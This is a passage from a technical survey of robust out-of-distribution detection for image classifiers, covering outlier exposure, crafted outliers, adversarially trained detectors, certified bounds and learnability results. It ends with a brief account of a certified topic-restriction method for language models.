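Ordinary networks nearly always gave more than 95% confidence on the scaled-up and clipped noise. Networks trained with ACET did so on 3.4% of these inputs for CIFAR-10 and on none for MNIST and CIFAR-100, but still on 50.2% for SVHN.

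### Photographs as outliers

Noise lacks the edges, textures and objects of real photographs, which may be why training on it does so little for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure uses photographs instead. Hein and colleagues describe it as similar to CEDA, with outliers drawn from existing large image collections. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* describes a version in which training pairs each normal image with a random outlier and widens the gap between their log probabilities.

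The method involves no crafting, so it is a useful baseline for the methods that do. It is hard to beat on collected images, though it did much worse on the images that Yoon and colleagues' search generated. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that training on collected outliers works only when they closely resemble the foreign inputs the network will later receive, which they think is usually not the case. The experiment with keyboards and porcupines fits this view, since a network trained with cups as outliers learned to reject bottles but not hamsters.

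Collecting outliers also takes a lot of work, and Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOOD* that some useful ones can't be photographed because they don't exist. Several methods therefore generate outliers to suit a particular data set or network.

### Generated outliers

An early example is the confidence-calibrated classifier of Kimin Lee and colleagues, which Sehwag and colleagues later attacked. The classifier trains on artificial outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator and a second network train against each other. The generator learns to make images at the low-density edge of the training data.

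The idea is reasonable, but it did poorly in later comparisons. Liao and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as the training data and five other image collections as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the GAN-trained classifier accepted 87.36% of the outliers, while an ordinary classifier accepted 80.15%. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability* suggests that this is because images at the edge of the training data may not be OOD at all. Both papers promoted competing methods, so there was little incentive to tune this one carefully.

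*Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability* proposes a method called FIG, which needs no separate generator because it derives one from the classifier. It relies on the entropy of the class probabilities, H = −Σ p_k log p_k. With ten classes, H is 2.30 for an even split and close to 0 for near-certainty. FIG treats an image as more probable the lower its entropy, then looks for probable images:

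1. Start from random pixel values.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that should lower the entropy, and add a little random noise.
3. Clip the values to the permitted range, and repeat until the confidence settles, which takes 10 to 100 steps.
4. Train the classifier to label normal images correctly and to have high entropy on the crafted ones, using one crafted image for every ten normal ones.
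5. Craft new images against the updated classifier, and continue.

At the start of training, the classifier's confidence on the crafted images was close to 1. By the end, the same search produced images with a confidence of about 0.1, the lowest possible with ten classes. FIG therefore passes the test of repeating the search, although the search is short and the classifier trained directly against it.

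The paper also compares FIG with training on plain Gaussian noise. The table shows the AUROC of ResNet18 classifiers, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar photographs (four collections, each in a resized and a cropped version).

| Training data | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | FIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.893 |

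Training on noise produced nearly all of the gain on SVHN but almost none on the two CIFAR data sets, where only the crafted images helped. The CIFAR result is some of the best evidence for the repair premise, because the crafted images came from a search for the classifier's own failures and the improvement appeared on natural photographs that the search did not use. The gain varied a lot. Compared with noise training on CIFAR-10, FIG raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.990 on resized TinyImageNet pictures but only from 0.869 to 0.880 on resized Caltech256 pictures.

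Two further experiments show why step 5 matters. Detection was worse when the researchers kept using the original classifier to craft images than when they updated it. They attribute this to new vulnerabilities that appear as training changes the network. Images crafted against one architecture also generally did less to repair another. A fixed library of fooling images is therefore a poor substitute for searching for new ones. This would also help explain why a single batch gave such weak protection in 2025.

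Performance declined when training used more than one crafted image for every ten normal images. The proposed explanation is that some crafted images are in-distribution, so training on too many of them makes the classifier less confident about normal inputs.

### Outliers just across a class boundary

BOOD takes a different approach to making outliers. It starts from real images that the classifier nearly confuses with another class, and pushes them slightly too far:

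1. Train an encoder that gives each image an embedding close to CLIP's embedding of its class name.
2. Move each embedding in small steps that increase the classifier's error, and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
3. Keep the 5% of embeddings that needed the fewest steps.
4. Push these across the boundary and a little beyond it. Two extra steps worked best.
5. Give the results to Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, in place of the embedding of the class name. This produces 1,000 outlier images per class.
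6. Train a classifier to label the real images and also to separate them from the outliers, using a score computed from its outputs.

Liao and colleagues compared BOOD with DreamOOD, an earlier method that uses the same image generator but takes its embeddings from low-likelihood regions. The table gives the average share of foreign images that each classifier accepted when set to accept 95% of normal ones.

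| Training data | Ordinary classifier, confidence score | DreamOOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.15% | 40.31% | 10.67% |
| ImageNet-100 | 48.08% | 38.76% | 35.37% |

BOOD raised the corresponding AUROC from DreamOOD's 0.902 to 0.974 on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.920 to 0.924 on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. The gain on CIFAR-100 was also uneven, with BOOD accepting 0.22% of the images in one collection but 40.55% of those in Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On ImageNet-100, BOOD accepted 51.88% of texture images, while a detector that only measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space accepted 12.92%.

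Liao and colleagues removed parts of the method and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. When they pushed randomly chosen embeddings across the boundary instead of the nearest ones, the classifier accepted 44.26% of foreign images. When they kept the nearest embeddings but did not push them across, it accepted 99.61%, with an AUROC of 0.078. These generated "outliers" must have been close to ordinary pictures of the classes, and the training taught the classifier to reject its own normal images. Pushing an embedding too far is also risky, since it can turn into a good example of the neighbouring class.

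All of these tests used collected photographs. There is also reason to doubt that training on outliers of this kind would protect the network from fooling images. The classifier is unsure near a class boundary, but it labels a fooling image with near-certainty, and Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that such images lie deep inside a class region. Training that adjusts the network near its boundaries could leave the interiors of those regions unchanged.

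### Inverting the network after every round

TIE, a training method by Suhail and colleagues, keeps the extra class from the 2014 experiments but updates it during training. The class starts with Gaussian noise, and after each of the 20 rounds TIE adds uncertain images from network inversion, about 1,000 per class.

The uncertainty of an image with class probabilities p_1 to p_m, counting the extra class, is

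1 − Σ(p_i − 1/m)² / (1 − 1/m).

Uncertainty is 1 when the probability is split evenly among the classes and 0 when one class has all of it. With eleven classes, a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.01 for each of the others gives about 0.21. An inverted image goes into the extra class if its uncertainty is more than half a standard deviation above the average for training images. This threshold falls as the classifier becomes more certain about its training data.

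Training with TIE sends far more out-of-distribution images to the extra class than training with fixed noise alone. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with fixed noise put 25.1% of SVHN's house numbers and 39.2% of CIFAR-100's pictures in the extra class, while one trained with TIE put 88.2% and 83.6% there. Suhail and colleagues check the remaining images with a conventional detection score. This catches nearly everything for a classifier trained on MNIST. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, about 66% of the CIFAR-100 pictures that reached this second check still passed it, even with the best score, so about 11% of all CIFAR-100 pictures would pass both checks.

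These results provide little evidence about fooling images, because TIE leaves out the inverted images that the classifier labels confidently, which are the ones FIG trains on. Two of the same researchers had built a generator of confidently classified counterfeits, but the TIE experiments don't include such an attack on the finished classifier.

### Detectors trained on perturbed inputs

ACET trains a classifier on perturbed noise. Azizmalayeri and colleagues extended this approach to a separate detector, ATD. The detector has to withstand perturbations of both normal and out-of-distribution images, because an attacker may want to get an out-of-distribution image accepted or a normal one rejected.

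ATD has three parts. A feature extractor f, which has already been trained to resist perturbations, turns each image into a list of features. A generator G turns random numbers z into artificial features of foreign inputs. A discriminator D outputs the probability that a list of features comes from a normal image. The discriminator learns to maximise the average of

log D(f(x_in)) + ½ log(1 − D(f(x_out))) + ½ log(1 − D(G(z))),

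where x_in is a normal image and x_out is a collected outlier, in this case a photograph of food. Before each update, a search alters x_in to lower D and x_out to raise it. Meanwhile the generator trains to make D(G(z)) as high as possible. Its outputs are already attempts to fool the discriminator, so they need no further perturbation.

Features are easier to generate than images because they contain far fewer numbers. Much of the result also depends on the extractor. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with an ordinarily trained one, the AUROC with both sides under attack fell from 0.693 to 0.029. When they kept the original extractor but trained the discriminator without perturbations, the AUROC was 0.511.

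The next table compares ATD with two other detectors for CIFAR-10. The results are averaged over eight collections of images from outside CIFAR-10, including digits, flowers, birds and household objects. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels. ALOE is outlier exposure that perturbs both normal images and outliers during training. The third detector applies the Mahalanobis score to a vision transformer with no special defence.

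| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Foreign images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, confidence score | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATD was tested against a 100-step search and the other two against only a 10-step search, so the comparison, if anything, understates ATD's advantage. Its training outliers were all food images, but it remained effective on attacked images from eight unrelated collections. Of the repairs tested on CIFAR-10, ATD is the clearest example of one that worked against both a renewed search and different kinds of foreign images.

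The protection is far from complete. An AUROC of 0.693 means the attacked detector ranks nearly a third of the pairs of normal and outlying inputs in the wrong order. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the AUROC is 0.553, only slightly better than guessing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also suggest, from a small two-dimensional example, that the two kinds of protection conflict. Training on perturbed normal points widened the accepted region around the normal points, while training on perturbed outliers narrowed it. All the attacks stayed inside a perturbation ball, so the results don't cover rotated images, generated faces or nearly black canvases with a few dots.

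### Costs in accuracy and computation

Most of these repairs hardly affect accuracy on normal test images. The figures for the GAN-trained classifier come from Liao and colleagues' comparison.

| Repair | Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling class, whole network retrained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| ACET | MNIST | 99.49% | 99.34% |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | 91.13% | 91.56% |
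| ACET | CIFAR-100 | 68.03% | 67.76% |
| GAN outliers | CIFAR-100 | 79.04% | 70.12% |
| BOOD | CIFAR-100 | 79.04% | 78.03% |
| BOOD | ImageNet-100 | 87.64% | 87.92% |

The methods differ more in computing time. Retraining AlexNet with a fooling class took Nguyen and colleagues about ten days on one graphics processor of the time, so fifteen rounds on ImageNet would have taken about five months. ACET makes 40 passes through the network to find each worst-case noise image, so training takes roughly 40 times as much computation as usual. BOOD took about 16.7 hours on CIFAR-100, including 7.5 hours to generate 100,000 images. FIG is much faster and can craft 556 small images per second, so the 5,000 it needs for one pass through CIFAR-10 take about nine seconds.

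ATD's main drawback is that it performs worse on unaltered images. Its AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.995 for the undefended vision transformer, though some of that gap may come from the different architecture. An operator who expects accidental out-of-distribution inputs rather than attacks might reasonably prefer the undefended detector.

Accuracy on in-distribution test images also does not show whether a repair has made the network reject unusual inputs that have a correct label, such as sketches of animals it knows. The retrained AlexNet lost no accuracy on photographs, but it put 45 of the 70 Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class. People had recognised and named something in all 70.

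## Guarantees for inputs nobody has crafted

A search may find no failures because it was too weak. ATOM and ACET, two methods that train on perturbed outliers, had near-perfect published results under attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the four published models again with better-adapted searches and found that three had almost no defence.

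The models had been trained to withstand changes of eight brightness levels, but the new attack used changes of at most 2.55 levels (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1). With SVHN's house numbers as the foreign images, it lowered the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 version of ATOM from 0.996 to 0.086. Yoon and colleagues' black-box search, which allowed changes of about the same size, had barely affected ATOM. For the CIFAR-100 versions, the AUROC fell to 0.002 for ATOM and 0.000 for ACET. Only the CIFAR-10 version of ACET kept a high AUROC, at 0.876.

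Meinke and colleagues also retrained both methods with their own network design, outliers and limit of 0.01. This time ACET failed on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.046 on attacked house numbers, and ATOM reached 0.241. On CIFAR-100, ATOM did much better, with an AUROC of 0.670, but its accuracy was only 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network. This kind of training evidently gives inconsistent results, and an operator can't tell from a weak test whether it has worked.

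Gradient searches work poorly on these networks because training for low confidence flattens the output around outliers. If every unit in a ReLU layer receives a negative value, the layer outputs zeros and the gradient is zero. The search then has no direction to follow, even if a confident region lies slightly further away. Meinke and colleagues therefore started from several versions of each image, including one with reduced contrast, added a black-box search, and kept the highest confidence found. A better attack might still find inputs with higher confidence.

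### Carrying bounds through a network

A certificate is an upper bound on the network's confidence over every input in a stated region, usually a perturbation ball around an outlier. The bound holds regardless of which inputs an attack has found. The highest confidence in the ball lies between the highest value an attack has found and the certified bound.

The attacked AUROC uses the highest confidence the search found for each outlier, and the guaranteed AUROC uses the bound. The true worst-case AUROC lies between them. A detector without a useful bound has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.

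Interval bound propagation computes such bounds with little computation. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and works out the limits for each layer in turn. For a unit's upper limit, it multiplies positive weights by the inputs' upper limits and negative weights by their lower limits. For the unit's lower limit, it swaps the two input limits.

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2a − 3b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The largest possible value of 2a − 3b is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.9, and these limits become input bounds for the next layer.

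The limits are always valid but can be loose, because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units both output a, their difference is always 0, but the method uses their separate ranges and can only bound the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so the method works best on shallow networks trained to keep the bounds tight.

### Training for a low bound

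*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) builds this calculation into a training method called GOOD. For each outlier, GOOD computes an upper bound on the difference between every pair of class scores and converts these into a bound on confidence. With ten classes, if no score exceeds another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 0.23. Training then lowers the largest difference.

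With SVHN as the normal data, GOOD had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100 photographs for changes of up to 0.03. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% of an ordinary network of the same design.

CIFAR-10 was harder because the training outliers, a large collection of small web images, included pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. Training the network to give all of them low confidence also made it less confident about normal images, and the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.843 to 0.700. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case bound to only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. This raised the AUROC on unaltered images to 0.856 but lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 0.542 to 0.423.

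GOOD loses accuracy mainly because its architecture is shallow. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1%, the same as an ordinary network of that design, but a deeper ResNet-18 reaches 95%. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with different outliers, its accuracy was about 87%. On CIFAR-100 they could not get its accuracy above 25%.

### A separate discriminator

ProoD, the method that Meinke and colleagues proposed, avoids this cost by certifying a second, smaller network. This discriminator estimates p(in|x), the probability that an image x is in-distribution. The main classifier can have any architecture and estimates p(y|x, in), the probability of class y if the image is in-distribution. For foreign images, ProoD gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The combined probability is

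p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · p(in|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(in|x)).

The classifier's probability p(y|x, in) can't exceed 1, however badly an attacker fools it. Replacing it with 1 and collecting terms gives

p(y|x) ≤ ((K − 1)/K) · p(in|x) + 1/K.

An upper bound on p(in|x) over a perturbation ball also bounds the combined confidence. With ten classes and a bound of 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 anywhere in the ball.

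The discriminator has only five layers and is trained to accept normal images and to reject outliers even at their interval bound. The classifier is then trained by outlier exposure while the discriminator stays fixed. The classifier detects most unaltered outliers itself, so the discriminator matters mainly when an attacker has fooled the classifier.

The discriminator is trained as if half of all inputs were out-of-distribution, so it gives normal images scores that are too low. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to its score before they train the classifier. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds that an image is normal by about 20. This helps performance on ordinary images but greatly weakens the guarantee, since a bound of 0.2 becomes 0.83 and the limit on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

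### Low confidence far from the data

ProoD also reverses the effect in the ReLU theorem, where confidence approaches 1 as an input grows. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights and receives only nonnegative values, because they come from ReLUs. Along a ray from the origin, these values eventually change linearly. None can keep falling without dropping below zero, so each either grows or stays constant.

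If at least one value grows, its negative weight drives the discriminator's score towards minus infinity. Then p(in|x) tends to 0, and every class probability tends to 1/K. The exception would be a direction in which all the values stay constant, but Meinke and colleagues searched for one 100 times and found none.

Like the theorem, this property matters mainly for data without fixed limits, so it provides little protection against fooling images.

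### What the guarantees achieve

The next table gives results for changes of up to 0.01. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of nine types of animals. "GOOD" is the retrained version with the bound on 80% of outliers.

| Normal data | Method | Foreign images | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | SVHN | 94.91% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
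| CIFAR-10 | GOOD | SVHN | 87.39% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | SVHN | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 94.99% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | SVHN | 77.16% | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ProoD | Aircraft | 97.25% | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of outlier exposure and doesn't collapse completely under attack, as outlier exposure does. But its guaranteed AUROC is only 0.533 on house numbers, barely above guessing, and 0.674 on aircraft, which means almost a third of the pairs could still be in the wrong order.

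ProoD does worse when judged at a fixed threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it accepted 9.1% of unaltered house numbers and 0.5% of unaltered aircraft, but after the attack it accepted every image in both sets. The threshold must be low enough to accept normal images on which the network has low confidence, and its confidence on the altered outliers was high enough to pass too.

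Tighter bounds would hardly help, since ProoD's AUROC under attack and its guaranteed AUROC differ by at most 0.014 in the main tests. The weak point is the discriminator, which on its own reaches an AUROC of only 0.726 on unaltered images of house numbers. Larger discriminators did no better.

### Small balls around chosen outliers

A ball of radius 0.01 covers a range of at most 0.02 for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-sized image, or about one part in 10^5219 of all possible images of that size. Changing one black pixel to white takes an image outside the ball around it, so a certificate for a black canvas would not cover SPOOF's nearly black fooling images.

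If a ball is large enough to contain a normal photograph on which the network is rightly confident, no valid upper bound on confidence in that ball can be low. A certificate for all OOD inputs would therefore need a description of the OOD region that excludes every normal image, and nobody has one. Even a moderate increase in radius weakens the guarantee. When Meinke and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 8/255 (eight brightness levels), ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.461 to 0.392.

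The guarantees also depend on the outliers used in training. For CIFAR-10, replacing one large collection of outlier images with another lowered the guaranteed AUROC on house numbers from 0.533 to 0.488 and raised it on smoothed noise from 0.382 to 0.558. The type of out-of-distribution image tested matters even more. GOOD trained on MNIST's digits had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.994 against greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures but only 0.033 against handwritten letters.

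Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks. It replaces a classifier's output with the average of its outputs on many noisy copies of the image. This average can't change abruptly, because two nearby images have similar sets of noisy copies. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 copies per image in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, and allowed a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

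These certificates also cover only small regions. At the noise setting used, a smoothed confidence of 0.99 gives a radius equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 1.3 brightness levels. When the smoothed confidence is 0.5 or less, the method gives no bound, yet the evaluation assigns the image a score of 0, as if it were an obvious outlier. The reported guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 on CIFAR-10 is therefore too high.

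Franco and colleagues also put a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier to remove noise from the image. The average AUROC under attack rose from 0.642 to 0.832, but the guarantee for pixel changes stayed at about 0.595. They acknowledge that the diffusion model's randomness makes standard attacks less effective, so some of the gain may come from weaker attacks.

### When detection cannot be learned

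All these methods rely on training outliers that somebody chose. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a detector could do without them. They call detection learnable if some training method, given only a growing number of normal examples, approaches the lowest error its detectors can achieve. It must do so at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and foreign sources considered.

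If normal and foreign inputs can come from any pair of sources, detection isn't learnable for any useful set of detectors. Suppose both sources sometimes produce the same blurred picture. A detector should accept it if foreign inputs are rare and reject it if they are common. The training pictures are all normal, so a detector can't learn from them how common foreign inputs will be.

Even when normal and foreign inputs don't overlap, a detector trained only on black and white cats can't determine whether a ginger cat is foreign or a rare normal input. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable without overlap if the detectors have a finite VC dimension and at least some of them can accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way, and it is normally finite for networks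 of a fixed size.

This result does not strictly apply to digital images, because there are only finitely many of them. But a detector that only accepts or rejects images is then learnable only if the set of detectors it is chosen from includes almost every possible way of dividing the images. A network would need roughly one bit of parameters for each possible image, so the exception has no practical value.

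*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves that detection becomes learnable under a stronger assumption, that normal and foreign inputs are separated by a known minimum distance. A detector that accepts only inputs closer than that distance to a training example will never accept a foreign input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all normal ones. However, it can need an enormous number of examples, since new photographs are usually far from all the training photographs in pixel values.

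The gap may be easier to find in a network's internal features, which many practical detectors use. This could help explain why these detectors do well on collected images. Crafted inputs can remove the gap, as Liang and colleagues showed by giving X-rays almost the same features as ordinary photographs.

The impossibility results show that no detector can succeed against every source of out-of-distribution inputs without some assumption about those sources. They don't rule out detectors that make such an assumption, as GOOD and ProoD do by training on outliers.

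### Newer guarantees

*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data (2026)* describes a detector that learns ranges of normal values and tries to reconstruct each record. A certified version limits how far the reconstruction can be from a fixed default when a record falls outside those ranges. The limit held for every such record tested, but the certified version detected anomalies less well, with a mean AUROC of 0.851 compared with 0.908 for the ordinary version.

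*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* certifies the false-alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning from suspicious inputs. In one test, an attacker moved the features of each foreign input towards those of the nearest normal one. The average false-alarm rate stayed below 6%, as intended, but the share of foreign inputs detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the features had moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. Some of the inputs may have been practically normal by then, but a limit on false alarms does not protect against missed outliers.

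Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) propose an uncertified defence in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. It takes the median of a detector's scores on noisy copies of an image and also measures how much the scores vary. They report that it improves AUROC under attack by up to 0.40 over earlier methods. Their main tests use projected gradient descent, so the history of ATOM is a reason to be cautious about these results.

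The widest coverage comes from a method for language models. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, bound the probability of a given off-topic reply for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on the permitted topic:

1. The main model proposes a reply y to the prompt x.
2. VALID compares the reply's probability under the main model, L(y|x), with its probability under the guide, G(y). The guide never receives the prompt.
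3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where N is the reply's length in tokens and k is a chosen constant, VALID returns the reply.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

The chance of returning y is at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on each try, and at most T times that over all T tries. An attacker can change L by rewording the prompt, but can't change G. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic reply a probability of 0.01, then with k = 2 and one try, the chance of returning that reply is at most (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−28.

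The bound on the chance of giving any off-topic reply is much weaker, because it is the sum of the bounds for individual replies. For replies of 20 tokens, the sum is about 10^12 times the guide's chance of going off topic, so it is useful only if that chance is well below one in a trillion. Emde and colleagues can't calculate this sum because nobody can list every off-topic reply, so they instead check the bound for each reply in a finite test set.
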